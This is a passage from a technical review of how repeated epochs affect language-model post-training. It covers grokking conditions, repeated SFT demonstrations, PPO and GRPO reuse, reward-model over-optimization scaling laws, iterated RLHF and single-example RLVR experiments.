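| | Division modulo 97 | Addition modulo 113 | Zephyr's DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,656 | about 3,830 | about 64,000 |
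| Source of the labels | Exact rule | Exact rule | GPT-4 ratings |
| Weight decay | None | 1 | None |
| Training accuracy near 100% | Under 1,000 updates | Under 1,400 updates | About 2,000 updates |
| Held-out accuracy near 100% | About 1 million updates | 10,000 to 14,000 updates | Training ended at 6,000 |
| Epochs by then | About 110,000 | 10,000 to 14,000 | 3 |

**An exact rule.** Every sum has one right answer, and a short formula gives all of them. Lambert's RLHF Book describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Nobody has a formula for which of two helpful answers a person will prefer, and different people would need different formulas. Most preference data, by its nature, therefore doesn't meet this condition. It can when the labels follow a checkable rule, such as whether an answer is correct or has the requested number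 of words. The rule can have exceptions if they are systematic. For example, Power and colleagues' networks learned an operation that divided when the second number was odd and subtracted when it was even.

Grokking does not strictly need clean labels. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced 35% of the labels in a modular addition task with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorized the wrong labels and still got nearly 100% on held-out equations. With enough weight decay, it stopped fitting the wrong labels and gave the true answers instead, so its training accuracy settled near 65%. With far more corrupted labels or far fewer training equations, the network only memorized.

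Errors in preference labels are harder to overcome. When 35% of labels are wrong and there are 97 possible answers, the right label is still about 180 times as common as any particular wrong one. With only two possible labels, as in a preference pair, it is less than twice as common. The random labels also had no pattern, whereas wrong preference labels can depend on response length or one labeler's taste, and a network can learn that pattern as a rule.

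Outside arithmetic, noise often makes models generalize first and memorize later, the reverse of grokking. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a simple network learns the true signal first and is then harmed by memorizing the wrong labels, as Arpit and colleagues observed with images. The reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues likewise did best on held-out pairs after one epoch. Developers can remove some errors by paying for several judgments per pair, but not real disagreement between people.

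**Enough distinct examples.** The critical dataset size for a preference principle is unknown. Memorizing preference labels probably takes little capacity, because each label holds at most one bit of information. Zephyr had 7 billion parameters for 64,000 labels, or about 110,000 parameters per bit, compared with about 13 in the division experiment. This ratio is a crude measure, because efficiency depends on how large the parameter values are, not how many there are. But it suggests that training puts little pressure on a large policy to give up memorized labels.

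Shortcuts complicate the comparison, as in the counting argument of Sagawa and colleagues. Suppose a rule has cost $c$ and gets a fraction $e$ of the labels wrong, and the network memorizes each of those labels at a cost of 0.1. With $n$ distinct pairs, the total cost is $c + 0.1\,e\,n$. The next table uses invented costs for three solutions that all fit every training label. The principle gets 16% of the labels wrong because the labelers are inconsistent.

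| Solution | $c$ | $e$ | Cost at 1,000 pairs | Cost at 5,000 pairs | Cost at 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0 | 100% | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Length, exceptions memorized | 20 | 40% | 60 | 220 | 820 |
| Principle, exceptions memorized | 300 | 16% | 316 | 380 | 620 |

Length is the most efficient solution up to about 11,700 pairs, and the principle is after that. If length predicted the labels as well as the principle did, it would stay more efficient however many pairs there were. Real networks can share parameters between solutions, so the comparison won't be this neat. More epochs give training time to find the most efficient solution, but only new pairs can change which solution that is, because repetition leaves $n$ unchanged.

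Developers can collect more preference pairs if they have the money, but it's unclear whether any affordable number would cross a threshold. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's held-out accuracy by about 1.1%. This gain was steady, unlike the sharp transition in the ungrokking experiments.

**Regularization.** Zephyr's developers trained it without weight decay, but adding it would have changed very little. As usually implemented, weight decay shrinks every parameter in each update by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 1. Over 10,000 updates, that would shrink a parameter about 22,000-fold if gradients from the data did not counteract the decay. With the same λ and Zephyr's peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 6,000 updates would shrink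 a parameter by at most 0.3%.

Much stronger weight decay would also shrink the parameters that hold what the model learned in pretraining. This is a concern because in the ungrokking experiments, a general skill disappeared during long training on a small dataset with weight decay. It may be safer to pull the parameters toward their starting values instead of toward zero. Power and colleagues found that this also improved generalization, though somewhat less than decay toward zero did. Ordinary weight decay already works this way with LoRA, because setting the added parameters to zero restores the starting model.

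**Very long training** is also a choice. A million updates at Zephyr's batch size would be 500 epochs, but the number of updates needed for grokking can vary. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a method that accelerated grokking more than 50-fold by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient. Some preference experiments have also used more updates than Zephyr. The five-epoch run on Stack in *A Long Way to Go* had about 125,000 updates at its reported batch size of four pairs. The division network had started generalizing by that many updates, but it had been through its data more than 10,000 times, compared with five for the Stack reward model.

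Developers could meet most of these conditions with an artificial task, such as training a small reward model from scratch on pairs labeled by an exact rule. The result would show whether the preference loss allows grokking, but it would be weaker evidence about a large pretrained model and ordinary human labels.

### What researchers have found in language models

Researchers have reported something like grokking in pretraining. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that trained on most of its text only once. They counted a text as memorized when its loss was low and stable. They then gave each checkpoint light instruction tuning and tested it on benchmarks. Scores on groups of related questions rose well after the loss on similar training texts had leveled off, and the delay was longer for harder material.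 They found no single point at which scores jumped across all the data.

This is a looser definition of grokking. Li and colleagues note that repeated exposure does not cause the low loss in near single-pass training, so what they call memorization differs from what the arithmetic networks did. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the study has no held-out set and that instruction tuning may explain some of the gains.

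Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether they gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. For five grammatical patterns, the models generally reached 80% accuracy sooner on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. The gap was larger than in random splits of the same size. However, phrases that appear in the training text also tend to be more common, which may make them easier for the models. Any delay was also short, because training lasted only 2,000 updates.

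In reinforcement learning, "grokking" often means a sudden jump in performance on the training problems themselves, without an earlier stage of perfect memorization. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses the word for policies that make little progress on their training problems for a long time and then suddenly solve them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theory of such jumps, in which practice on easier problems gradually builds the features that harder ones require.

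As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a demonstration of grokking in a reward model or a DPO policy. This is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because few developers train long enough to see it and many stop when the held-out loss rises. But the usual conditions of preference tuning give little reason to expect it.

Models can keep improving in later epochs of DPO without grokking. Zephyr's chat scores rose in the second and third epochs, after its training accuracy was already perfect, but one epoch had already made it better than its SFT model, so it had no long stretch of memorization without generalization. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), accuracy leveled off only at the fifth epoch of DPO for one model and the fourth for another, but such gradual gains look like ordinary learning.

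A sudden late jump in held-out accuracy would need careful interpretation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking often looks dramatic because of the chosen metric and can look less remarkable in plots of the loss. Accuracy on preference pairs depends only on whether each margin is above zero. If the margins on many held-out pairs rose gradually from −0.1 to 0.1, accuracy on those pairs would go from 0% to 100%, but their average loss would fall only from 0.74 to 0.64. A jump on ordinary held-out pairs could also come from a shortcut the model learned late.

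## Repeating demonstrations: when memorization and better performance coincide

The reward models in earlier sections often got worse on new pairs as they memorized more of their training labels. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, however, models that have memorized their training data completely can give much better answers to new questions.

In an early example, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on demonstrations for 16 epochs, although its loss on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after one. The extra epochs improved the answers according to both human judges and the reward model, so the team chose the final SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score.

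Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, saw the same split with far less data. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations. The loss on 2,000 held-out answers from Stack Exchange rose during training, while ChatGPT rated the model's answers as more and more helpful. Since the loss did not track helpfulness, the researchers picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 extra prompts. Human judges found this checkpoint's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

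The loss on held-out demonstrations can rise while the model's answers improve, because the loss measures the probability of one particular wording. Suppose a good answer could continue with either of two words, and held-out demonstrations use each half the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that point. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss there rises to 1.20, but the answers are just as good.

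### Fewer demonstrations, more epochs

In both of these projects, more epochs also meant more updates, so longer training could explain the gains. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of updates fixed in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three open pretrained models on long chains of thought, demonstrations that reason through a problem in writing, often for thousands of tokens, before answering. Each update used one demonstration, so 51,200 updates could cover 51,200 demonstrations once or 1,600 demonstrations 32 times. They tested the models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 competition math problems each, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

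Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on these tests after one epoch on 51,200 demonstrations and 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600. The table shows each model's average test accuracy, with token accuracy in parentheses. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in a sample of training demonstrations that the model ranks as the most probable next token.

| Epochs | Demonstrations | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
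| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

At a token accuracy of exactly 100%, a model that always wrote its most probable token would reproduce each demonstration word for word from its prompt. At 98%, it would still get about 100 tokens wrong in a 5,000-token demonstration. The gains leveled off as the models approached full memorization, so Kopiczko and colleagues propose adding epochs until token accuracy is close to 100%, then stopping. This rule needs only the training data, but it requires some care, since Qwen3-4B did best at 96% token accuracy and had lost 6 points by the time it reached 100%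 at 32 epochs.

Qwen3-4B's decline may be due to less variety in the demonstrations rather than to repetition itself, because each successive row of the table has fewer demonstrations as well as more epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't determine how many demonstrations to use.

More demonstrations could still help at a given number of epochs if they were good. In a second experiment, the researchers trained Olmo3-7B on math solutions written by other models. With 16 epochs on solutions from Qwen3-8B, increasing the demonstrations from 400 to 1,600 raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase made almost no difference (20.6% and 20.8%).

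The main comparison is fairly convincing. The researchers tuned the learning rate on the one-epoch run and reused it everywhere else, which should, if anything, favor one epoch. They list only one random seed and the AIME sets are small, so gaps of a few points mean little. But the gain from repetition is much larger than that and appears in all three models. By the usual measure these models were badly overfitted, since their training loss was near zero and their loss on held-out demonstrations was rising.

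### How much of the gain comes from finishing

The researchers cut off every answer at 30,000 tokens. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within that limit after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer can't be correct, so some of the improvement must come from learning to stop, and the GPQA results show how much.

| Training of Olmo3-7B | Answers finished | Correct, out of all | Correct, out of finished |
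|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 51,200 demonstrations | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 epochs, 12,800 demonstrations | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 epochs, 3,200 demonstrations | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy tripled, but the finished answers were no more accurate than before. The paper's main results give somewhat lower GPQA scores for these settings (11.5%, 20.2% and 34.0%) but show the same pattern. The simplest reading is that, on GPQA, repetition taught the model to finish its answers and did little to improve its reasoning.

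However, the one-epoch model may have finished mainly on easy questions. If so, getting 41% right on nearly all the questions takes more skill than getting 43% right on the easiest third. The averages over all three tests suggest this, because accuracy divided by the share of finished answers falls from roughly 72% after one epoch to 44% after 32, which would be strange if both models had finished the same kinds of problem. A better test would stop every model at the same length and make it give its best answer.

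It is also unclear why repetition helps a model finish its answers. Each demonstration contains one end marker, so at a fixed budget every model trained on the same number of them. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models trained on similar data wrote very long answers early in training and kept exploring unproductive paths. Later their answers became shorter and more accurate. So a model that has only half learned to reason at length may copy the exploring before it learns how to conclude.

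### The form of reasoning and its content

Repeating demonstrations helped about equally whether their final answers were correct or incorrect. Kopiczko and colleagues split Qwen3-8B's solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo3-7B on each set. After 16 epochs and 6,400 updates, the model averaged 34% when trained on the incorrect solutions and 32% when trained on the correct ones. If the demonstrations taught mathematical facts, the incorrect ones should have hurt performance.

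This suggests that the model learns a form of reasoning, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again, and takes little from the content of the examples. But the two sets also contained different problems. Kopiczko and colleagues point out that the incorrect solutions probably come from harder problems, which may be more useful to train on. A solution can also have many correct steps and still end in the wrong answer.

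Ren and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the content altogether. They trained Qwen3-14B on chains of thought about Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's accuracy rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 37.5% to 43.8% on a coding test. The game involves hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, but solving it takes search, backtracking and checking. Training on real math solutions still gave much higher scores, 66.0% and 55.1%, so content matters too.

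The choice of demonstrations mattered. When Ren and colleagues trained the same model on short human-written solutions of uneven quality, its coding score fell to 20.4%. Model size also mattered. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the good math data gained little or nothing, and its answers stayed long. The researchers think such a model imitates the verbosity of the demonstrations without learning the procedure, which is called learning a shortcut in work on preference data.

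### Possible causes

Kopiczko and colleagues don't establish why repetition helps. One possibility they raise is that it brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining, much as Zhou and colleagues argued for LIMA. That would explain why a few hundred demonstrations can be enough and why their final answers matter so little, but not why 400 demonstrations seen 128 times should bring out those abilities better than 51,200 seen once.

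*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that addresses repetition directly, but tests it only on small artificial tasks. In one task, a network receives 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to learn that the label is the product of six of them. It learned this in about 1,500 updates when trained on 16,384 examples, and in more than 2,000 when trained on all of the roughly one million possible examples. Every update used the whole training set, so the smaller set needed only about a hundredth of the computation.

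They attribute the speedup to chance imbalances in the data. A small random sample never represents all the possibilities evenly, and repeating it pushes the network in the same accidental direction each time. This makes the later layer grow, which helps the earlier layer learn useful features faster. Two experiments support this explanation. Training first on a small set with random labels gave a comparable speedup, so the labels didn't need to carry any information. Adjusting the starting size or learning rate of individual layers removed much of the advantage of repetition.

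The result with random labels may only superficially resemble the one with incorrect solutions. The networks trained on random labels started from random parameters, while Olmo3 and Qwen3 were already pretrained. Neither study tested whether the growth of different layers explains the gain on long chains of thought.

### Later evidence and its limits

Ren and colleagues also repeated the central comparison with a different dataset and model, training Qwen3-14B for 640 updates of 32 demonstrations each. The model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight epochs on 2,500 demonstrations, but 48.0% after one epoch on 20,000. The smaller, repeated set also did better on most of the other tests. Their best result, 66.0%, came from eight epochs on all 20,000 demonstrations, with the same number of updates but eight times as many demonstrations in each. Repetition therefore helped more than variety when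 the total amount of training was small, but variety still helped when there was more training.

Training for 16 epochs with the usual declining learning rate did no clear harm. Overfitting appeared when the researchers doubled the learning rate and kept it constant for 16 epochs. Scores fell on most tests, including math, and the answers grew longer again.

Long training can also damage other abilities. Kopiczko and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU and found that many epochs on 200 demonstrations reduced accuracy less than the same number of updates on new ones. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured instruction following and found a larger drop. They tuned models on 5,000 examples of practical business tasks. The loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two epochs, while the judged quality of the task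 outputs held steady or rose through eight. Over the same period, one model's score for following general instructions fell from 0.73 to 0.34, which a developer evaluating only the business tasks would have missed.

O'Neill and colleagues recommend new examples over extra passes because replacing repeated examples with new ones lowered held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. This doesn't contradict the results on long chains of thought, because the comparisons used held-out loss, which predicted output quality poorly in the same study.

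Held-out loss is more informative when reinforcement learning comes next. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained models on math demonstrations (SFT), then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Eight epochs gave better scores than two after SFT but visibly worse ones after reinforcement learning. For a Llama model, held-out loss after SFT had a rank correlation of 0.94 with performance after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.75 for accuracy after SFT.

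*Solvent* (2026) reports a similar reversal in planning how to make chemical compounds. A model trained for three epochs of SFT started reinforcement learning ahead of one trained for a single epoch but finished behind it, at 47.4% against 53.4%. The likely reason is a loss of variety. A policy that has memorized its demonstrations may try fewer approaches for reinforcement learning to reward. Token accuracy is a reasonable stopping rule if SFT is the last stage of training, but it may allow too many epochs if another stage follows.

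### Why preference pairs may behave differently

InstructGPT's SFT model and its reward model both overfitted after about one epoch, as measured by held-out loss. That loss is only a rough guide to whether an SFT model writes good answers, because it measures how well the model predicts answers someone else wrote. Held-out pairs test a reward model directly on its task, which is to predict which answer people prefer. When a reward model's held-out accuracy falls, as it did after extra epochs on PRISM, the model has therefore become worse at predicting preferences.

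A preference pair also carries much less information than a demonstration. A 5,000-token demonstration gives the model 5,000 targets, most of which depend on patterns that recur in other demonstrations. A preference label holds at most one bit, which the model can memorize without learning why one answer was better.

Errors also matter more in preference data than in demonstrations. A wrong preference label reverses the one thing the model was supposed to learn from the pair, while a chain of thought with the wrong final answer can still contain thousands of tokens of useful reasoning.

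SFT and preference losses can both keep falling indefinitely, but in SFT this soon makes little difference to the model's output. Once the model gives every token of a demonstration a probability of 0.99, more training can hardly change what it would write there. The margin on a preference pair has no upper limit, so extra epochs can keep changing a reward model's scores or a DPO policy's answers.

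Part of the benefit also doesn't carry over to preference tuning. A reward model doesn't write answers, so it can't gain from learning to finish them, and a DPO policy usually starts from an SFT model that already finishes most of its answers.

The stopping rule based on token accuracy doesn't carry over to preference pairs either. The closest equivalent to token accuracy is the share of training pairs that the model orders correctly. Zephyr's chat scores kept rising after that share had reached 100%, while the reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues did best on new pairs well before they had memorized the training pairs. An experiment with a fixed training budget, ranging from one epoch on a large set of pairs to dozens on a small one, would show whether repeating pairs has any advantage. It would need to measure accuracy on new pairs and the quality of the policy's answers separately,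 because one can improve while the other gets worse.

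## Reusing prompts and comparisons in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on answers it has just written, so "another epoch" can mean several things. A developer can make several passes over one batch of sampled answers, have the policy write new answers to old prompts, or reuse old preference pairs to train a new reward model. A result about one of these practices is weak evidence about the others.

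### Repeated answers and repeated prompts

Sampling answers is slow because a language model writes them one token at a time. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that developers still usually discard the answers after one round of updates. PPO learns more from each batch by making several passes over it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used four passes.

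After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks a ratio ρ for each token, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling. It then maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer scored than expected, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If $A$ is positive, the token's gradient vanishes once the token is 20% likelier than it was at sampling. If $A$ is negative, the gradient vanishes once the token is 20% less likely. This limits how much the policy can learn from one batch, however many passes it makes.

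Extra passes can still lower scores. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) tested them in on-policy distillation, where a small model writes answers and learns from a larger model's predictions instead of from a reward. With 15 batches of answers, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8 on four tests after one pass over each batch and 48.5 after four. But in another setting, a model trained four times on each of 17 batches scored slightly higher than one trained once on each of 20 (38.9 against 38.0).

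Returning to a prompt is different because the policy writes new answers each time. A preference pair has the same two texts and the same label in every epoch. The gradient from a repeated prompt depends on how well the policy now answers it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, makes this easy to see. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and sets

$$A = \frac{r - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation in the group}}$$

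Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If six of eight answers to a prompt are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward gradient. All eight are correct 43% of the time when the policy succeeds on 90% of attempts, and 92% of the time when it succeeds on 99%.

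A policy rarely learns to recite its prompts, as Pappu and colleagues found after 70 epochs, but it can still overfit by becoming better at answering them than at answering new ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model for about 13 epochs to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. Its average reward was lower on validation prompts than on training prompts, which the paper describes as consistent with overfitting.

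If a reward model scores the answers, the policy can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Testing on new prompts won't reveal this if the same reward model scores those answers too, because it is likely to make the same kinds of errors on them.

### The first measurements of over-optimization

Developers can therefore detect overfitting by applying the same measure to different data, but they need a different measure to detect over-optimization. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against the first model and used the second as a test. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

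Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judgment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

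The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $D$ again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the results, the second of which Rafailov and colleagues later applied to DPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = D\,(a - bD), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = D\,(a - b\log D)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $D = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, where the policy is no better than at the start. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after testing up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

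Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those the reward model trained on, such as ones so long that extra length no longer helps. Random errors in the reward model don't easily explain the fall. Under simple assumptions about the noise, picking answers with high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the reward model's score, but it keeps rising.

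One of their control experiments tested repetition directly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and the researchers wanted to know whether they just needed more updates. Training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but one epoch on four times as many comparisons, which takes the same number of updates, did substantially better. The gold labels had no random noise, so the experiment can't show what four epochs would do with inconsistent human labels. The RewardBench 2 sweep had no such control.

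### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence the policy may use, $p$ the chance that any given answer is suitable for a given prompt, and $s$ the standard deviation of true quality among answers. The average gain in true quality is then at most

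$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, and provide no information about any other answers. If quality is normally distributed, the best of $N$ answers is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose $pM$ is 1,500. The logarithm is then 8, so the gain can't exceed 4 standard deviations, even if the KL divergence is above 8. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit only to 4.2. Raising it to 8 standard deviations would take about 40 trillion relevant comparisons.

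The limit applies no matter how the developer fits the reward model. Another epoch may help a policy get closer to the limit but can't raise it, because repetition adds no new comparisons. But the theory treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of any other, while a real reward model can learn a rule that covers answers nobody compared.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons, and smaller models trained for one epoch on 600 to 300,000 of them. The peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The first two fit almost equally well, and both imply that returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues optimized by selecting or reweighting sampled answers, and they left policy training and human preferences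 to future work.

### Pooling old comparisons

Iterated RLHF addresses the problem of unfamiliar answers by having labelers compare answers from the latest policy after each round. The developer then trains a new reward model and tunes a policy against it. The developer must also decide what to do with comparisons from earlier rounds, which involve answers from policies no longer in use.

Wolf and colleagues tested the options over four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating this kind of training. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model provided 1,000 comparisons per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main reward models had 70 million. Each reward model trained for five epochs and each policy for 6,000 PPO steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

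The main experiment restarted the policy from the SFT model in every round and compared three ways to train the reward models: on the pooled comparisons from all rounds, on the latest 1,000 alone, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds. Pooling consistently gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The equal sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. In the first round, gold scores became negative at divergences above about 200, but by the fourth round they stayed positive with all three methods.

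By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons as the others and, because each model trained for five epochs, four times as many updates. The control experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that the extra comparisons mattered more than the extra updates. The number of comparisons also seems to have mattered more than their age. Replacing some new comparisons with old ones changed little, but adding old ones to the new ones helped.

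This is good evidence for keeping old feedback, but not for training for more epochs. Each new reward model started from the same base model, so none trained on any pair more than five times. The gold model also applied the same standard in every round. If human labelers' instructions or tastes changed between rounds, old comparisons might conflict with new ones.

Keeping old reward models worked less well than keeping old data. Averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds was no better than using only the latest one, although it performed almost as well as pooling the data when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

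Gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. By their formula, covering a distance $D$ in $k$ rounds instead of one adds $bD\log k$ to the gold score. The second round adds $0.69bD$, the third $0.41bD$ and the fourth $0.29bD$. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which was the least reliable option in the AlpacaFarm experiments. Policies that continued this way carried over earlier over-optimization, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues found it most reliable to restart the policy and keep the comparisons.

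### Training on a single problem

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using RLVR to train a coding model because noise from a learned reward model could otherwise dominate the gradient.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained for mathematics, on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Each step used 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy, for a total of 1,024. The table compares this run with training on 1,209 problems and with two controls. It shows the percentage of correct answers on the 500 problems of MATH500 and the average percentage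 over six mathematics tests.

| Treatment | MATH500 | Six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Solved sail problem shown in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| RL on the sail problem, any readable final answer rewarded | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| RL on the sail problem, correct answers rewarded | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| RL on 1,209 problems, correct answers rewarded | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training accuracy on the sail problem leveled off near 100% before step 100, but the average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When the model trained on a geometry problem instead, the average test score rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Clear overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million answers. The model's solutions to that problem then mixed correct calculations with meaningless text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained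 readable, and it still got 74% on MATH500.

Much of this late improvement depended on an extra term in the loss that rewards varied output. Without it, the model trained on the sail problem improved little after step 150. This fits the GRPO formula, which gives no reward gradient when every answer in a group is correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra term makes the model try different approaches, while the reward on the sail problem keeps those approaches correct.

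They distinguish this from grokking on the grounds that weight decay made no difference. That argument is weak, since some networks grok without weight decay. A better reason is that test accuracy rose a great deal before training accuracy leveled off, so there was no long period of memorization without generalization.

The reported scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same six tests, but this is also true of the run on 1,209 problems. Of 14 problems tried alone, 12 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points, so the choice of problem mattered less than one might expect. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard for the model.

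### Abilities the model already had

A model can't learn much mathematics from one sail problem, especially one it could almost solve before training. The untrained model answered 12.7, which is more precise than the answer key's 12.8, in 58% of 128 attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model could already reason and that training brought this ability out. Kopiczko and colleagues interpreted repeated demonstrations similarly.

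The controls support this view. Showing the model the solved problem, without any training, gave nearly half of the average gain. Rewarding any readable final answer, right or wrong, gave two thirds of it. The untrained model often failed to produce a proper answer, and in one example it repeated the word "Highlight" without reaching a conclusion. A large part of the improvement therefore came from learning to finish an answer in the expected form, as with the repeated chains of thought.

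Training on one problem was less effective where the model had more to learn. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the specialized mathematical pretraining, rose from an average of 2.0% to 15.0% with one problem and to 22.0% with 1,209. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which already wrote long chains of thought, rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and to 49.1% with 1,209. The distilled model began to get worse after about 100 steps on a single problem, but it kept improving for longer with 4 or 16.

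*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), a follow-up, reports that training on one carefully chosen math problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several fields worked better than any natural one, and this kind of training beat training on larger datasets. The paper attributes the gains to the skills a problem requires, which would make the choice of problems matter more than their number.

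Training that brings out a policy's existing abilities can also narrow the range of approaches it uses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes each update as reinforcing the correct answers the policy sampled and suppressing the incorrect ones. A correct approach that is never sampled gets no direct reinforcement, so repeated training can favor the approaches the policy already uses most.

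### Fewer prompts with the same number of updates

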